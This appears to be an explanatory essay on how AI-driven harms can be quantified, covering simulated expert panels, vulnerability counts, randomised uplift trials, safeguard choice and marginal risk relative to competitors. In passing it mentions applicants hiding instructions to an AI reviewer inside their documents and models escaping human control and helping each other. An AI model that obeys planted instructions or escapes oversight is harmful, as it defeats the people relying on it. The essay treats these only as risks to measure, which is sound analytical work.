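In the repeated ransomware study, the wording of a question led to an error that reversed the direction of a comparison. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The panels had to estimate the average payment among victims who pay once attackers had AI. Most of the simulated experts instead started from the average over all victims, which is 0.3 × $550,000, or $165,000. After they adjusted for AI, their estimates were still below $550,000, so AI appeared to reduce ransoms. The direction reversed because the error affected only one of the two numbers compared. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human medians.

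Adding more simulated experts would probably not have exposed such a mistake, because four of the five on each panel made it. The choice of language model mattered more than professional background. Before discussion, experts with different backgrounds but the same language model differed by 2.4 points on average, while experts with the same background but different language models differed by 4.8. Discussion reduced the first difference to 0.5 points and the second only to 4.4, so close agreement within a panel is weak evidence that the panel is accurate.

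### Waiting for a tenfold rise

Records of real damage would provide a better test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a tenfold rise in damage as its example. If that rise never appeared in the records, the researchers would have to review the risk model's estimates and the factors they chose. The records could not contradict a prediction that AI will increase damage "significantly" as clearly.

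Even a prediction of a tenfold increase can be hard to refute, because it holds only under certain conditions. The cyber models assume that every attacker in the scenario has unrestricted access to AI and uses it. If only a tenth of attackers do, and each of them causes ten times as much damage, total damage rises by a factor of 1.9. Records that include other kinds of attack also make the increase harder to detect. If the scenario accounts for 5% of all recorded cybercrime losses, a tenfold rise in its losses increases the total by only 45%. Forecasters therefore need to state in advance how many attackers they expect to use AI and which records will count.

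Predictions of smaller changes are even harder to test. Ransom payments and other costs vary so much from year to year that nobody would notice a 20% rise due to AI. Even if damage rose tenfold, something other than AI could be the cause. The researchers add that AI keeps improving while attack rates change, which makes it hard to link a trend to any particular level of capability.

They expect at least one of the changes they predict to be large enough for security firms to detect. Once AI models can solve every task in BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software flaws, each gang in one of the ransomware scenarios should carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data. Firms that track such gangs could check this without knowing the total damage.

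The researchers also tried a quicker check on their baseline numbers. They altered three of the 12 probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one reviewer could spot errors of that size.

### When a count doubles

Software flaws are one of the few harm indicators with a large record. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

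A count of this kind depends both on how many flaws exist and on how many of them people find:

recorded flaws = existing flaws × share found.

Suppose a set of programs contains 1,000 flaws. People find 100 of them one year and, with better tools, 200 the next. The yearly count has doubled, although the programs are no less secure. Harm may even fall if developers fix the extra flaws before attackers discover them. The count would also double if the programs contained twice as many flaws and people found the same share of them, but then harm would probably rise.

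The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady at 1.4% while the total count doubled, so the number exploited must also have doubled, from roughly 700 to 1,400. If AI had found only flaws that no attacker would use, the number exploited would have stayed near 700 and the share would have fallen to about 0.7%.

The count of recorded flaws has clearly risen, but this doesn't show that harm has doubled, or even that it has risen. Attackers might have spread the same number of attacks over twice as many flaws, or security firms might have become better at noticing when attackers use one. The final number for 2026 could be higher, though, because attackers have had little time to exploit the most recently recorded flaws.

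A more useful indicator would keep detection as constant as possible. For example, a group of companies could count break-ins by the same method every year. If the count missed the same share of break-ins each year, the ratio between years would still be right. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests that large companies that face many attacks, such as Google and Microsoft, may be able to see changes in how often particular steps of an attack succeed.

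### Measuring the difference directly

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because researchers create both conditions they compare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

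Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for chance differences and the help from AI. An unusually well-equipped laboratory, for example, benefits both groups. So the researchers don't need a baseline from old records or an expert's guess about uplift. By contrast, the number of software flaws in 2025 is a poor baseline for 2026, because much besides AI changed between the two years.

A trial can find no significant difference even if AI does help. Suppose 4 of 76 novices complete the tasks without AI, and 8 of 77 complete them with it. The success rate is about twice as high with AI, but if AI had no effect, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. When so few people succeed in either group, a trial of this size could easily miss a real doubling. It would be much more likely to detect a tenfold increase, so a trial can rule out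 some sizes of uplift even when it can't show whether AI helped or hurt. Readers therefore need the range of uplifts that fits the results, as well as whether the difference was significant.

The trial also covers only novices, those tasks and the AI models of mid-2025. Much more capable models have been released since, and a person who completes laboratory tasks is still many steps away from causing an epidemic. Trials are expensive and quickly become outdated, which is why *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* relies on benchmarks instead. Its researchers hope to publish predictions before future trials of AI-assisted hacking begin. They could then check their risk models against a few outcomes, at least for single steps.

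### What a decision requires

Someone choosing between two safeguards may only need to rank them by how much damage they prevent. In the ransomware example with $48 million of yearly damage, suppose one safeguard cuts the chance of success by 30% and another cuts the number of attempts by 10%. The first prevents more damage whatever the total is, so if they cost the same and the company can afford only one, it should choose the first.

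Whether the safeguard is worth buying depends on the level of damage. If the damage is $48 million a year, a 30% cut saves $14.4 million, so a safeguard that costs $5 million is a good purchase. If the true damage is a tenth as large, the cut saves $1.44 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. Comparing safeguards against different kinds of attack also requires some knowledge of levels, because a 10% cut in a very damaging kind of attack can save more than a 30% cut in a minor one.

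Murray and colleagues rank the factors by the logarithm of how much AI multiplies each one. The baseline cancels out of this ranking, which makes it fairly robust to errors in the level of damage. But the step AI helps with most is not necessarily the best one for defenders to protect. That depends on how far each safeguard can reduce a factor, and at what cost. In the example, AI helps most with the chance of success, yet halving the number of gangs would prevent exactly as much damage as halving that chance, because the model multiplies the two factors.

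The rankings also changed from one scenario to another. In many scenarios, getting into the victim's system was among the steps where AI made the most difference, but in some the estimated chance of success at that step fell. If a security team uses these rankings at all, it should use the one for the kind of attack it faces.

Deciding whether a risk is tolerable requires knowing its level or an upper bound on it. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Knowing that a new part doubles this risk isn't enough to tell whether an aircraft meets the rule. The aircraft still passes if the risk was once in 100 billion hours, but fails if it was once in 1.5 billion.

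A rough estimate of the risk level is enough if it is far enough from the limit. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) proposes a method for estimating absolute AI risk to inform decisions throughout a system's life, but the method uses broad bands for likelihood and severity. If a regulator's limit is one in 1,000 a year, a band from one in a million to one in 100,000 is precise enough, provided that the assessors have good reason, beyond the band's width, to believe the risk lies within it. For biological attacks with AI, the lack of recent attacks sets some upper bound on past risk, but not on the risk from models that nobody has used yet.

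Jackson and colleagues observe that most work on catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios in words, with few ways to assign them probabilities or compare their importance. They think this makes the work hard to use for setting thresholds, ranking safeguards or comparing policies. Ranking risks takes less information than estimating their levels, but a list of scenarios doesn't provide a ranking either.

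They also describe a tradition that treats some risks as intolerable in principle. Governments agreed to treaties banning chemical and biological weapons on this basis, without needing to estimate yearly deaths first. A government could likewise prohibit AI systems with a particular ability. It would then have to measure the ability instead of the harm, and justify the ban on grounds other than a calculated risk.

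### Risk compared with what already exists

Many organisations avoid estimating a level by asking how much risk a new system adds. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, define this marginal risk as

marginal risk = risk of the new system − risk of the existing system.

They argue that the correct answers needed to measure either risk alone are often unavailable. Some are unknowable, such as whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if granted bail. Others take years to emerge or cost too much to collect, and some organisations prefer not to know how often their staff are wrong.

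Chen and colleagues give the example of an organisation in which two people score each application from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if the scores differ by more than a set amount. The organisation wants to replace one of the two with an AI system. Nobody knows which past decisions were right, so Chen and colleagues compare observable behaviour, such as whether a reviewer gives the same application the same score ten times in a row. Both kinds of reviewer were consistent, but the AI system was slightly more sensitive to rewording and agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. It also saved time but created new dangers, such as applicants hiding instructions to the AI in their documents. Under this method, if one system is better on some measures and worse on others, the two are incomparable until further tests or assumptions resolve the comparison.

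Consistency and agreement with people are only loosely connected to risk. A reviewer who gives every application a 3 is perfectly consistent, but the scores don't help anyone choose between applications. An AI system that corrects a common human bias will agree with people less often, although its decisions are better. The method therefore works only if people have reason to think that consistency and agreement are associated with good decisions in the case at hand.

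A small difference between two systems can be due to chance. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) compares two ways of evaluating bids for contracts. In 200 artificial cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2 percentage points lower when a person worked with an AI system than when two people worked together. The paper concludes that the new arrangement is no worse and slightly better, but 0.2% of 200 cases is less than half a case. If about 10% of decisions were inconsistent under each arrangement, and the errors were unrelated, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about three points. To claim that the new arrangement is no worse, the researchers would need to choose in advance the largest acceptable increase in inconsistent decisions and show that the results rule out a larger one.

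Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk wouldn't show that the new system is safe enough. Chen and colleagues assume that the existing system's risk is tolerable, which is a claim about the level of risk. This assumption is often reasonable for a process that has run for years without serious trouble, although that record may only mean that nobody was looking for mistakes.

### When the baseline is a competitor

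The assumption is much harder to defend when the existing system is another new AI model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies that 13 AI companies had published by October 2025. At least six of the companies referred in some way to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy contained a similar provision, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

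The argument is plausible for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from one model, a second model that offers the same help may add little risk. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and easier to estimate than absolute risk because catastrophes are rare. But they say the argument requires that attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. The company must also correctly judge the abilities and safeguards of its rival's model, although rivals keep many of the details secret.

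Accidents are different because they increase with the number of users. Suppose company A has 1 million users and weak safeguards, and its model gives dangerous health advice to ten users in every million each year. Company B has 9 million users and strong safeguards, and its model gives such advice to one in every million. Together they cause 19 cases a year. If B lowers its safeguards to A's level, the total rises more than fivefold, to 100, even though B's model is no riskier than A's for any single user.

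The total risk of losing human control over AI depends on how the risks from different models are linked. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. If both would fail in the same circumstances, the chance is still 1%. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post that dismisses marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous AI, notes that different projects' risks are correlated because they use similar technology. A second model would then add less risk than simple addition suggests. But two escaped models might help each other and do more harm than either could alone.

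Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose the yearly risk of some disaster is 1% without AI, and each new model raises the existing risk by a tenth. Every company can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even as the total risk grows.

| Models released | Total yearly risk | Increase over the previous model | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 10% | 61% |
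| 10 | 2.6% | 10% | 159% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 10% | 573% |

European transport regulators limit this kind of growth by requiring that a new system be at least as safe as the existing one, while a rule that accepts any "small" increase sets no such limit. Companies could also keep the baseline fixed, for instance at 2023 technology, so that the tenth model's report would show an increase of 159% instead of 10%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use. A fixed baseline would reveal the growth, but a regulator would still need to know whether the starting risk was 1% or one in a million to decide whether to allow an eleventh model.
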